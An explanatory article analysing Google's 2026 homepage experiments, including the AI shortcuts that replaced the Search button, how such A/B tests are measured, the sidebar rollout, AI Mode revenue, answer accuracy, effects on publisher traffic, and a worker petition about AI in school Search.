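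If 0.1% of visits went to the test group, Google would need about 314 million homepage visits to run the larger version of the test. Google hasn't published how many signed-out desktop visitors open the homepage, and the billions of searches it processes each day include many that start on phones or in the address bar. At 50 million visits a day, another invented figure, the test would take a little over six days.

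A real test would probably need more visits than the formula gives, because the formula treats every visit as independent, and one person might upload 30 files in a week. Google could avoid this problem by counting the browsers that started at least one AI task.

A test that tracks many measures will probably show some effects that aren't real. If Google checked 100 measures at the 5% significance level and the buttons affected none of them, about five would still appear to change by chance. Careful experimenters choose the main measure beforehand so that they can't pick whichever of those five looks best.

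### What would more clicks mean?

If AI tasks rose from 2.0% to 2.5% with the shortcuts, that would be strong evidence that the new page caused the rise, because Google assigned visitors at random. It would also be good evidence that the page met Stein's stated aim of helping people find features they didn't know about.

Clicks on the shortcuts would not show that the people who clicked were better off. Almost any button in such a prominent place will get clicks, some of them from people looking for the Google Search button. Someone might type "library opening hours", click Brainstorm because it was there, and then go back and press Enter. This is easy to overlook because Google, in describing its process, treats positive engagement with a feature as a sign that the feature makes Search more useful.

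Saharsh Agarwal (2026), of the Indian School of Business, ran an experiment on AI Overviews that measured both behaviour and satisfaction. A Chrome extension randomly gave people either ordinary Google results or the same results with AI Overviews removed. More than 1,000 people took part for two weeks, according to the researchers' summary in ProMarket. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks on unpaid links fell by 39.8%, and searches with no click rose by 34.5%. The number of searches people made didn't change.

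Click data alone can't show whether that was good for users. People may have clicked less because the summary answered their question, or because it pushed the links out of sight. Participants' self-reported satisfaction did not improve, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), so a large change in clicks can come with no measurable change in satisfaction. This result may not apply to the homepage shortcuts, which are a different feature that people have to choose.

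Counting successful tasks instead of clicks would help, but it can also mislead. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two AI models that draft emails. On the first request, both produce a usable email 90% of the time, but the better model's emails are more often excellent. Its users then trust it with harder emails, such as one raising a concern about their team's direction. Ninety users continue with each model, and 80 of the better model's users make a difficult request, compared with 10 of the weaker model's. Harder requests fail more often, so the better model succeeds on 72.2% of second requests, against 83.3% for the weaker model, even though the better model does at least as well on both easy and hard emails.

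The same could happen with Brainstorm. If it worked so well that people began using it for harder tasks, such as planning weddings instead of naming cats, its success rate might fall. Google would have to record what people were trying to do as well as whether they succeeded.

### Would the effect last?

People often try a new button because it is new. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, call this a novelty effect, a desire to use new technology that tends to fade. In a primacy effect, engagement grows over time instead. Clicks on the AI shortcuts might be unusually high in the first week, while people who missed the Google Search button might do better once they had learned to press Enter. A short test could therefore exaggerate both the benefit and the harm.

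Schwartz expected to stop noticing the shortcuts quickly. He wrote that 20 years of ignoring the I'm Feeling Lucky button might have conditioned him to ignore the new buttons too.

When an effect fades, its size usually changes more than its direction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants said a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Most agreed that novelty effects were common, but they disagreed about how often these would change a decision. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. At Pinterest, the effect of a badging feature on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% but stayed positive. If the invented rise of 0.5 percentage points shrank in the same proportion,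 a little under 0.2 percentage points would be left.

The workshop also identified exceptions, including one at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing deliberately made its results worse for some users. They put more effort into rewording their queries to finish the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* explains that worse results can increase the number of searches in the short term, so a rise in searches on the new homepage would also be ambiguous.

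An effect can also disappear for reasons other than novelty. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (Wang, Huang and Han, 2025) describes a nine-day test of search results on the Chinese app WeChat, with 333,870 participants. The new version ranked content higher if the user had viewed it in the previous week. After four days it seemed to increase clicks, but from the fifth day on there was no significant effect. The researchers thought users were unlikely to have noticed the change, so they doubted that people had tired of it. They attributed the early result to heavy users, who enter any test first and had the most recent activity for the new ranking to use. Frequent visitors to Google's homepage would also enter a test early, and they may be the people most likely to know about the Enter key.

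Hohnhold and colleagues at Google found a way to measure lasting changes in users' behavior. They ran two versions of a page for a long time, often about three months, and then gave both groups the same page. Any difference that remained had to come from what people had learned earlier. The researchers used such studies on search advertising, and Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, with good results for users and for the business.

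This method would suit Stein's aim well. Google could remove the shortcuts and see whether the test group then used the same tools under the plus sign more than the control group did. If so, the buttons had taught people to use the tools. But signed-out users are hard to follow for three months. When they clear their cookies or open a private window, they are randomly assigned to a group again, so someone who has seen the shortcuts for weeks may land in the control group. That would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

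### Who might the average leave out?

Suppose 1% of visitors rely on clicking the Google Search button, and half of them give up when it is missing. If they normally search as often as everyone else, total searches fall by only 0.5%, even though 5,000 people in every million visitors have given up on their search.

A test large enough to detect the benefit could easily miss this loss. If 80% of visits to the old page lead to a search (another invented figure), the rate on the new page drops to 79.6%. By the same formula, Google would need 160,000 visits per group to detect the drop reliably. The 12,500 visits per group that were enough to detect the rise in AI tasks to 2.5% would usually be too few. Even in a larger test, a few extra searches by other people could cancel out the loss.

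*What's the Harm? (2022)* points out that a change with no average effect can still hurt a sizable group. Researchers can't count the people harmed, because each person gets only one version and nobody knows what they would have done with the other. The paper develops a way to calculate upper and lower limits on the number harmed, using what is known about people before the test.

Measuring the effect on the homepage may be easier if Google has a record of which browsers had used the Google Search button before the test. It could then compare only those browsers across the two groups. Among them, the share of visits that led to a search would drop from 80% to 40%, and a few dozen visitors in each group would be enough to detect that drop. Finding those few dozen would take only a few thousand visitors per group.

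A test's averages can also mislead when people leave the service and are no longer counted. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated a streaming service that added advertisements between streams. Clicks rose in the first week, and the long-run effect on users who stayed was close to zero, so the change looked harmless. Including the users who had left made the total effect clearly negative. The researchers built those departures into the simulation, so it can't show how often this happens.

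### Which measures would help?

Google already lists abandoned queries among its measures. On the homepage, the most useful version would count how often people typed a query and left without submitting it, since they may have been looking for the button. Several other measures would help show whether people clicked the shortcuts because they were useful or just out of curiosity.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
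|---|---|---|
| Queries typed but not submitted | People who got stuck without the button | Some people change their minds on any page |
| Searches by people who used to click the button | Harm that the overall average hides | Google loses track of people who clear their cookies |
| Quick returns from an AI tool to the homepage | Accidental clicks | Some people get what they need in seconds |
| Repeat use after several weeks | Tools that people found worth using again | Frequent visitors have more chances to return |
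| Task success, from a short survey | Whether people got what they came for | The few who answer may not be typical |
| Visits to Google over several months | People who lost confidence and went elsewhere | The effect may take longer to appear than the test lasts |

Google should compare everyone in the two groups on these measures, including people who never used the new buttons. People who click Brainstorm when it is prominent probably differ from those who look for it under the plus sign, so comparing only those two sets of people would lose the benefit of random assignment.

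Even then, Google would have to decide how many failed searches it would accept in return for more people finding a useful tool. Participants in the industry workshop agreed that experiment results are only one of several factors in a launch decision. Google's standard is to launch a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people, but a change with this result would help some people and hurt others, so Google would have to choose whose experience to count.

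## Did the test become permanent?

By late November 2026, at least some people had a Google homepage with the three AI shortcuts and no Google Search button. Google had not announced that everyone would get this page, but on 19 November it announced a global release of the sidebar, a collapsible panel of recent AI searches on the desktop homepage. Several news sites reported that the same redesign removed the button. They are probably right, but as in August, very few people described seeing the page themselves.

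### The shortcuts after August

The test was apparently still running on 1 October, more than seven weeks after the first reports. That day, Schwartz published a screenshot of the AI shortcuts alongside one of the traditional page, which he called "the normal look". Most people presumably still had the old page.

Seven weeks is an ordinary length for an experiment, so it is weak evidence about the results. Google can stop a test at any time, so letting this one run suggests that it had not seen a large drop in searches. It may have missed a small drop or considered one acceptable.

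That article reported that I'm Feeling Lucky, the other traditional button, disappeared for some visitors once they began to type. Khushal Bherwani, who had also posted the August buttons, spotted the change, and Schwartz reproduced it. Google was therefore experimenting with both traditional buttons that autumn, although I'm Feeling Lucky was still on the homepage in the November reports.

### How the sidebar spread

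On 14 October, *Google Testing AI Mode Left Sidebar On Main Google Search Results Page* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that AI Mode's existing sidebar had also appeared beside ordinary search results. It had a small Google logo, a history of AI conversations, a way to start a new one, and the settings icon.

Damien Andell, who posted the screenshot, thought Google had released the sidebar to everyone. Schwartz couldn't get it in any browser and suspected a test. Andell's mistake is easy to make because someone in a test group sees the new design on every search, as they would after a full release.

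Schwartz had the sidebar on his own results page by 30 October, and wrote that day that it was "not fully rolled out". The official announcement came almost three weeks later.

### Was Google removing AI Mode at the same time?

During those weeks, two people found pages with less AI than usual. One was Len Raleigh, head of the company Optimize My Firm, who opened Google in an Incognito window and got a homepage without AI Mode. *Google spent months pushing AI mode* (Steele, 2026) covered the discovery on 3 November and raised the possibility that Google might return to a more basic search engine.

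Ten days later, Schwartz (2026) reported a similar find by Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*. Gabe's results page had no AI Mode tab, and its AI Overview lacked the "Ask anything" box for follow-up questions.

These were probably tests, though neither article quotes Google confirming one. Raleigh still had AI Mode on other machines and in other sessions, and Steele reported that neither Android Authority nor Search Engine Roundtable could reproduce the page. A small test would produce this pattern, because an Incognito window can be assigned to a different test group. A brief fault that hid the button would produce much the same pattern.

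Google can sensibly test more AI and less AI in the same week, because adding the sidebar for some people shows whether a new feature helps, while taking AI Mode away from others shows what an existing feature is worth once people are used to it.

Google could check whether the AI Mode button is useful by hiding it from 1% of visitors for a month. If those visitors searched as much and came back as often as everyone else, the button would probably be adding little. If they came back less, Google would have a good reason to keep it. Google couldn't have learned this as well from the test before the original launch, because some of the early clicks would have come from curiosity.

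Companies also sometimes withhold a feature from a small group after launching it to everyone else, so that they can keep measuring its effect for months. Engineers call this a holdback, and Gabe might have been in such a group. Because Google's experiments overlap, one person could have had the new sidebar but no AI Mode tab.

Some observers suspected that Google was checking how AI Mode affected its advertising income. Schwartz mentioned that theory, but added that Google has always hidden certain features from some users in tests. The sidebar announcement came six days after his article, which makes a general retreat from AI Mode look unlikely. Google could still remove a particular button or tab.

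### What made "a big difference"?

Stein announced the sidebar in a post on X that included a video. *Google Officially Rolls Out Collapsible Sidebar On Search* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as writing that people were coming to Search with more questions that "aren't just one and done", and that the sidebar was a simpler way to pick up where they had left off. Someone planning a wedding, for example, could open last week's AI Mode conversation straight from the homepage. Schwartz didn't much like the design but thought it might lead people to make more queries.

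Stein also wrote that in testing the sidebar had "made a big difference for making progress & continuing to explore the web". His post did not mention the AI shortcuts, and Google has not published a result for them. His remark can easily be mistaken for a result of the August test because Mehta recalled the August redesign and then wrote that, as Stein noted, "that test might have made a significant difference".

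Success with the sidebar would be weak evidence that the shortcuts work, because the two features serve different people. The sidebar helps people who have already used AI Mode return to an earlier conversation, while the shortcuts are meant for people who don't know the tools exist. Regular users could like the sidebar even if newcomers ignore Brainstorm.

Even for the sidebar, the size of the improvement is unclear, because Stein gave no figures. If the share of visitors who reopened an earlier AI search rose from 1% to 2%, Google could truthfully say that the number had doubled, although 98% of visitors had not used the feature. "Making progress" is also vague, and could refer to follow-up questions, finished tasks or something else that Google counts.

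Stein didn't specify which page the test was on, either. The sidebar that Andell and Schwartz saw in October was on the results page, where people have just searched for something. Homepage visitors haven't searched yet, so they might use the sidebar more or less often.

### Did the Google Search button go too?

Mehta reported on 20 November that Google was phasing out the button as part of the global release. Gerke put the same news in the headline *Google schafft den klassischen Suchbutton ab* ("Google is abolishing the classic search button"). iMagazine followed in Polish on 21 November with *Wkrótce nie poznasz najpopularniejszej strony świata. Google podjęło decyzję* (2026).

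iMagazine first credited Stein with the news of the global release and then went straight on to the missing button, so a reader could easily think he had announced both. The post that Mehta and Schwartz quote covers only the sidebar. Neither Mehta nor iMagazine quotes anyone at Google on the button.

Other coverage concentrated on the sidebar. Slashdot's *Google Is Putting AI Chats Right On the Homepage* (2026) quotes a passage from The Verge that calls the redesign "yet another big change" and mentions the AI Mode button of 2025 and the larger search box of May 2026, but not the Google Search button. Dent's *Google's latest home page redesign makes Gemini even more prominent* (2026) notes that Google was going ahead despite complaints from users and employees. Its headline doesn't indicate whether the redesign included the three shortcuts.

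Schwartz's article on the announcement mentions only the sidebar. Its omission of the shortcuts is slightly stronger evidence that they had not become part of the standard page, because he had reported on them in August and October and was more likely than most journalists to notice such a change. But the article is very short, and he wrote it within hours of Stein's post.

The best evidence that the button had gone is a second-hand account of one person's page. On 23 November, The Yeshiva World's *SEARCH SHAKEUP* reported that a journalist at the technology site CNET got a homepage with the sidebar, the three shortcuts and I'm Feeling Lucky, but no Google Search button. This account shows that the shortcuts and the sidebar had appeared together, as Mehta described.

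Mehta doesn't describe opening the page or name anyone who had opened it. The details may have come from Stein's video. If so, they are probably reliable about the design Google intended, but not about how many people had it. iMagazine's description matches Mehta's so closely that it probably isn't a separate observation.

Google may be releasing one new homepage that has the sidebar and the shortcuts but no Search button, or it may be releasing the sidebar to everyone while still testing the shortcuts on some of the same people. The Yeshiva World leans towards the second explanation, since it called the whole redesign a limited test and wrote that Google hadn't announced whether everyone would get it. The report must be wrong about the sidebar, which Stein had announced four days earlier, but it could be right about the button.

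The shortcuts are somewhat more likely to be part of a single new homepage with the sidebar than a separate test. If they were still a small separate test that included, say, 5% of people, only one in 20 people with the sidebar would also have them, and the CNET reporter would have had to be one of those few. However, a missing Google Search button is more newsworthy than a new sidebar above the usual buttons, so people who had the sidebar and the old button may not have written about it.

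Google could settle the question by saying whether it plans to remove the button for everyone. Otherwise, screenshots from a few dozen people with the sidebar would help a lot. If many of them still had the Google Search button weeks after the announcement, the two changes are probably separate.

### Who has the new page?

The CNET reporter got the new page when he was signed in and the old one when he signed out. In August, according to The Next Web, the new page appeared only when users were signed out.

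Google may have moved the shortcuts from one group to the other. It would have a reason to start with signed-in users, because signed-out users would probably have no saved conversations to see in the sidebar.

But chance could also explain what the reporter saw, since signing out may put the same person in a different group. If half of all accounts and half of all browsers had the new page, a quarter of people would get it only while signed in, and another quarter only while signed out. His experience shows that the change reached at least one signed-in user, but not that signed-out users had stopped getting it.

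Stein said "globally", so Google is evidently not limiting the sidebar to the United States, though it may not have reached every country on 19 November. According to iMagazine, Google is making the change in waves from its own servers, and some users, including some in Poland, may have to wait weeks. It added that some AI Mode features reach Poland late. The article gives no source for this timetable, but gradual releases are normal for a website of this size.

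A gradual release can use the same kind of numbering as a test. Google might first give the new page to browsers numbered 1 to 10 out of 1,000, then to those numbered up to 100, and later to the rest. If a serious fault appears in the first stage, Google can stop after only 1% of browsers have received the page. Browsers that get the page early keep it as the share grows, while a browser numbered 900 may not get it until the end, however often the user reloads.

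Google can announce a change well before a particular visitor sees it, and a small holdback group may not get the change even after the release is finished. The AI Mode button also reached some browsers before others in 2025. The latest sighting of the new page is the CNET reporter's, so it is unclear how many people still had the Google Search button in early December.

Stein announced the sidebar for the desktop homepage, and Mehta described changes to the homepage on the web, so neither gives reason to think Google's mobile app is losing a button. A missing button would also matter less on a phone, because the on-screen keyboard usually has its own search key.

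## What are the arguments for and against leading visitors to AI tools?

Google's public reason for the AI shortcuts is that many people don't know what Search can do now. That is a sensible reason to move three tools out from under the plus sign, but a weaker one for removing the Google Search button, because the mostly empty homepage has room for a fourth button.

Google could have tested the effect of removing the Search button by giving one group the shortcuts with the button and another the shortcuts without it. If both groups found the tools equally often, removing the button would not have helped achieve Stein's aim. Google may well have made this comparison, since it probably showed more than one set of buttons in August, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

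### Do people know what Search can do?

AI Mode had about one billion monthly users by late October, and AI Overviews had about 2.5 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology newsletter Platformer.

If everyone who used AI Mode also saw an AI Overview, about 1.5 billion people a month saw AI Overviews without using AI Mode. Some of them presumably don't know AI Mode exists, as Stein's reason implies. Others must have noticed the AI Mode button, which has been in the desktop search box since July 2025, and decided they didn't want to use AI Mode. The totals don't show how many people are in each group, and a shortcut helps only those who don't know about AI Mode.

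A monthly user could also be someone who typed one follow-up question under an AI Overview and never came back. And the totals don't cover the three tools in the test. Someone can use AI Mode every day without learning that it can read PDFs, so Stein could be right about "Ask about files" even if nearly everyone had heard of AI Mode.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said in October that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. This is decent evidence that AI Mode meets a need the old search box met badly. But people choose AI Mode when they have a long question, so the figure doesn't show that someone typing "library opening hours" would be better off there.

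A survey would test Stein's reason more directly. Google could ask a random sample of homepage visitors whether Search can answer questions about a file, then compare the answers of those who had seen the shortcuts for a month with the answers of those who hadn't.

### Competition and habit

People outside Google have suggested other motives. These are inferences, because Google hasn't given any of them as its reason for the test.

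The most convincing argument for leading visitors to AI tools is competition from chatbots. Michael Smith, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) that Google used to compete with Bing and some sites few people had heard of, but now faces competitive products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington thought Google was "cannibalizing its own product" and had to, because otherwise somebody else would.

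The choice of shortcuts fits this explanation well. People commonly use chatbots to make pictures, ask about a document and talk through ideas, and few people would think of using a search engine for these tasks. A person who would otherwise open ChatGPT to get ideas for a wedding toast might stay on google.com after seeing a button marked Brainstorm. Tom's Guide pointed out that Google has a big advantage because billions of people already know where its homepage is.

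The Next Web thought Google chose signed-out users deliberately, because it knows least about them and they are the most likely to be trying something else. That Google knows least about them is true almost by definition, but the claim that they are the most likely to be trying something else is a guess, and the article gives no figures for it. People are also signed out because they are using a library computer, have opened a private window or have never wanted a Google account. A CNET reporter got the November page only while signed in, which is another reason not to rely on this explanation.

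Google may also want to change people's habits. In the Tom's Guide article, Amanda Caswell described the new page as teaching people "a new way to Google", after the company had spent decades teaching them the old one.

This explanation is hard to tell apart from Stein's, because a page meant to inform people about a tool would look much like one meant to get them into the habit of using it. If Google only wanted to inform people, it could restore the Google Search button once they had learned about the tools, whereas it would have more reason to leave the button out if it wanted a lasting change of habit. The November reports that Google was phasing out the button therefore fit the habit explanation slightly better. They also fit the possibility that Google found few people clicked the button and wanted the space.

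### Does AI Mode make more money?

So far, AI Mode seems to bring in less advertising revenue than ordinary search, which weakens the suspicion that Google is sending people to AI tools to earn more from ads.

On the October earnings call, an analyst asked Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, why growth in search revenue was slowing when people were making more queries. Schindler said one reason was that people were using AI Mode more, and it makes less money than traditional search, according to Newsroom America.

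Revenue from "Google Search and other", the line in Alphabet's accounts that includes search advertising, rose 12% from a year earlier to $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Growth had been 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Meanwhile, Pichai said the number of queries was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years.

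About a third of the 12% revenue growth came from higher ad prices and the rest from more clicks. In Alphabet's filing, paid clicks (clicks on ads) rose 8% and the amount advertisers paid per click rose 4%, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Together, these increases account for the 12% (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12).

Pichai didn't say by what percentage queries grew. If they grew by 15%, a hypothetical figure, paid clicks per query would have fallen by about 6%. That could be because people got more answers from AI and clicked fewer ads, as Shah described, or because they asked more questions that advertisers don't care about, such as follow-ups about a PDF.

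Google expects AI Mode to earn more later. According to Steele, Schindler said he felt "very good" about its direction because ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode had shown promising results outside the United States. Google was also preparing to show American users ads when they ask follow-up questions. Pichai said in July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), that the cost of an AI Mode response was the lowest since launch.

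Tom Davenport, a Babson College professor who studies AI, told Marketplace that Google's weakness was temporary and that the company had always been good at making money from new features. But David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, said investors worried about AI "cannibalizing the franchise" needed to see faster growth in Search, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

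Advertising therefore explains the change only if Google is accepting lower revenue now in the hope of more later. That is a reasonable strategy for a company that fears losing the users altogether, so the advertising explanation largely depends on the competition one. It also applies only to AI Mode, and Google hasn't published what it earns, if anything, when someone makes a picture or uploads a file from the homepage.

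### Was it $500 million or $500 billion?

Steele linked a possible retreat from AI Mode to a $500 million fall in Alphabet's value. The correct figure is nearly $500 billion, which Alphabet lost on 29 October, according to Miller (2026) in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*. Marketplace made a similar mistake by writing "half a billion dollars", although it called the loss the second biggest ever.

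The correct figure is $500 billion. The shares fell 12.6% that day, so a $500 billion loss means Alphabet was worth about $4 trillion. If the loss had been $500 million, the whole company would have been worth about $4 billion, which is roughly three days of its revenue.

Steele also wrote that Schindler attributed the $500 billion loss to AI Mode's advertising, but Schindler was answering a question about slower revenue growth, on a call the day before the 12.6% fall. Newsroom America attributed the fall largely to worries about Alphabet's spending on AI infrastructure, up to $205 billion in 2026. AI Mode's weaker earnings were part of the bad news, but the $500 billion doesn't measure what AI Mode has cost Google.

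### A search page with no search button

The simplest objection to the new page is that nothing under the box mentions searching the web. This hardly matters to regular visitors, who know what a text box under the Google logo does. A child or someone new to computers may need more help, as Google's early testers did.

Stein replied in August that most people press Enter anyway, and Google presumably has records that support this. But none of the press reports on the August test or the November redesign cites an independent count.

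The claim that most people press Enter instead of clicking the Search button is quite likely true, because their hands are already near the key after typing a query and reaching for the mouse takes longer. However, "most" could mean 55% or 99%, and the case for removing the button is much stronger at 99%.

Stein's claim about "most people" may be based on a total that includes searches from phones and the address bar. If so, it could be true of Google users overall but not of people who open google.com on a desktop computer, the only people the change affects. They may also be more attached to the old page than others.

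An outside researcher could estimate fairly cheaply how many people need the button, using a Chrome extension like the one in Saharsh Agarwal's experiment on AI Overviews. The estimate would probably be too low, because people who install research software tend to be comfortable with computers.

Even if very few visitors use the Search button, the objection to replacing it would remain, since some of those who do use it for accessibility reasons. Google could address most of the objection by adding something like the blue Send button it tested in January, which would still leave room for all three AI shortcuts.

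### Could people end up in an AI tool by mistake?

Someone who types a query and then looks for a button to click will find several, and in the best-documented version of the August page, most of them led to AI tools. Mehta assured people in November that they will get regular results unless they click AI Mode "intentionally". That is true of people who know what the buttons do, but the objection is that others may open an AI tool without meaning to.

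Visitors are more likely to click some AI tools by mistake than others. Someone looking for a library's opening hours is unlikely to click Create images, but might try Ask about files because its name contains the word "ask", or Brainstorm because its name is vague. The AI Mode button is probably the easiest to click by accident, because it sits at the right-hand end of the search box, where many other websites put their search button. It was there before the test, so removing the Google Search button didn't create that risk, but may have increased it by taking away the obvious alternative.

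Opening AI Mode by mistake usually does little harm. Someone looking for opening hours may well find them there, with links, and can go back if not. The harm is greater when people don't realise that they are reading a generated answer, because they then have no particular reason to check it.

How often this happens is an open question.

### How often are the answers wrong?

The best-known recent figure for how often AI Overviews are wrong is 10%, from a report that the AI company Oumi produced for The New York Times in April 2026. Steele repeated it, along with an estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

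The estimate of 20 million wrong answers an hour is probably the 10% error rate multiplied by the number of AI Overviews Google shows. That would mean 200 million AI Overviews an hour, or 4.8 billion a day, which is possible for a company that handles billions of searches daily. This estimate adds no new evidence about accuracy, and if the 10% is off, the hourly figure is off by the same proportion.

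Steele doesn't say how many questions Oumi used or how it chose them, and both matter. A model might get one in ten obscure dates wrong but almost never miss the capital of France. Without that information, the 10% figure is better read as a sign that errors are common than as the chance that a particular answer is wrong.

The figure is also hard to use against the homepage change because someone who presses Enter can get an AI Overview too. It doesn't cover AI Mode, whose default model Google changed in May, after Oumi's report came out. AI Mode's error rate could be lower, or higher because people ask it harder questions.

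The homepage change should be judged by how many extra errors it causes. Suppose that, out of a million visits, 5,000 people use an AI tool to answer a question they would otherwise have looked up through ordinary search. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, 500 of them get a wrong answer. If 4% of them would have got a wrong answer through ordinary search, 200 of those errors would have happened anyway, so the change adds 300. The 5,000 and the 4% are invented, and no one has published a figure for either.

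Glyn Moody argued more generally in Techdirt's *Why Google’s New AI-Saturated Search Page Will Be A Disaster* (2026) that the pages behind an answer may be wrong or misleading, and that the model may add errors of its own. He expected most people not to open the links because the answer would look good enough. If he is right, a generated answer does more damage than an equally wrong web page, since a person who gets a list of links sees that there are several sources and may notice when they disagree.

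Google replies that AI Mode can fall back to web results, but this helps only when the system detects that it is unsure. Google also advises users to check important answers elsewhere, but Moody argues that few will.

Errors also matter less for some of the shortcuts. A bad cat name from Brainstorm does no harm. A mistake about the late fee in a library's rules could cost someone money, but they have the file and can check it.

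### Do websites lose visits?

Websites lose visits when Google answers a question so fully that people don't click through. Tom's Guide argued that a homepage that steers people towards AI answers could speed this up. Moody thought it would especially hurt Wikipedia, newspapers and other publishers, because Google would use their material while making the links to them less prominent. He based this partly on a picture from Google's May announcement that shows the links in a small panel on the right. The picture may show AI Mode rather than the ordinary results page, but that would strengthen his point about a homepage that leads people to AI Mode.

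The evidence on AI Overviews supports the objection. The strongest comes from Agarwal's randomised experiment, in which the summaries cut clicks on unpaid links by 39.8%. Techdirt also cites July 2025 research from the Pew Research Center, which found that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared. Pew's comparison is weaker evidence of cause unless the summaries appear at random, because the questions that trigger a summary may lead to fewer clicks anyway.

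Reddit, one of the sites Google links to, reported in October that its traffic from search had fallen meaningfully, and warned that daily users might decline by a low double-digit percentage by the fourth quarter, according to Newsroom America. Its traffic could have fallen for many reasons, including changes to how Google ranks it. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would increasingly push people to log in, which would end free browsing for both people and bots. This may matter more than the drop in traffic, because if other sites do the same, Google's AI tools will have less of the open web to draw on.

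Google argues that AI brings people to Search more often. Pichai said in July that AI Mode was increasing the total number of queries and that AI features were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week".

Two billion clicks a week would be about 8.7 billion a month, or only three or four a month for each of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews. Five billion a week would be about nine a month each. More importantly, publishers want to know how many clicks there would have been without the AI features, and Pichai gave only the number that happened.

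More queries could make up for fewer clicks per query. If clicks per search fall by 39.8%, people would have to make about 66% more searches of that kind for websites to get as many visits as before (1 / 0.602 ≈ 1.66). Agarwal found no increase, though two weeks may be too short for people to start using Google for new things. Google's figure for query growth covers all searches and might include follow-up questions in AI Mode. In that case, someone who asks for a library's hours and then types "what about Sundays?" has made two queries and perhaps visited no websites.

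The three shortcuts probably differ in how much they reduce visits to websites. Someone who uploads a tenancy agreement and asks about the notice period may never have planned to search the web, in which case no website loses a visit. "Create images" might replace a visit to a stock photo site. "Brainstorm" seems the most likely to replace ordinary searches, since a person planning a wedding might otherwise have read several sites about it.

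None of these studies measured the effect of removing the Google Search button. They compare results pages with and without a summary, or count errors in the summaries. If nearly everyone who used to click the button now presses Enter, they get the same results page as before and websites lose nothing. Caswell, who raised the objection about websites in Tom's Guide, thought the button was "just a symbol at best" and that the damage had already happened.

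### The petition about Search in schools

On 19 November, the day Stein announced the sidebar, a union published a petition by Google workers about whether schools can switch AI off and still use Google Search. Despite the timing, it was not a protest against the new homepage.

*More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026) reports that the dispute began on 3 November, when Google announced new controls for schools. Search and several Gemini products would be off on American primary and secondary pupils' accounts until an administrator turned them on. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said Search and AI were "deeply integrated", so a school that wanted no AI at all would have to do without Search. Google later clarified that schools could turn on Search without the Gemini products, but that Search would still include its built-in AI features.

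The petition, "Let Students Search", asks Google to let schools turn off those features and keep the rest. *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) reports that the Alphabet Workers Union-CWA organised it and that more than 550 employees had signed by 21 November. Parents and educators made the same demand outside Google offices in six cities. Senator Ed Markey wrote to Pichai about the policy on 9 November.

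The workers argued that teachers should decide how AI enters a classroom, and that the rule went against Google's stated mission of making information universally accessible. They also worried that if schools lost trust in Google and switched to other providers, the people who build its education products could lose their jobs.

Phillips's argument about integration is not very convincing on technical grounds, because Google's Web filter already limits results to text links. Schools would need a way to lock the filter so that pupils couldn't switch it off, and Google would have to keep AI answers out of it as Search changes. Both look possible, though they would take work. The argument is stronger if Phillips meant that Google doesn't want to maintain two versions of Search.

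The workers' complaint, like the objections to the homepage, is about how easily people can use Google without AI. But the school rule is much stricter. A visitor to the new homepage can ignore the shortcuts, press Enter and then choose the Web filter, whereas a school under the November plan would have to accept Search with AI or block it for every pupil. A Google spokesperson said the approach "isn't final", and the controls are due to start in early 2027.
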